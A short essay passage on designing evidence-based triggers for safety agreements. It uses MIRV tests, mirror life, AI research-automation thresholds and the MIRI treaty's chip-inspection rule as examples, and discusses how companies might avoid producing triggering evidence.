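A trigger works best if outsiders can easily tell whether the event has happened. A first flight test of a MIRV would have been a good trigger. A working mirror ribosome might be another. Sana Zakaria's suggestion that scientists agree now on the warning signs for mirror life is a step toward setting such triggers. "A model that can automate AI research" is a much worse trigger, as METR's difficulty with Anthropic's threshold shows.

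The trigger also has to come early enough for the measure to work. If inspectors need two years to prepare and the evidence gives only six months' warning, the parties must either prepare the inspectors in advance or choose an earlier sign. Earlier signs are usually weaker, so they cause more false alarms.

Once evidence can trigger action, some people will try not to produce it. A company might keep each training run just below a limit or avoid a test that it expects to fail. One remedy is to treat missing evidence as a trigger too. The MIRI treaty draft does something like this by requiring owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

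The parties can also agree on what evidence would end a restriction, which makes a mistaken one easier to correct. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA in response to evidence, whereas the ban on bombing from balloons expired on a fixed date.
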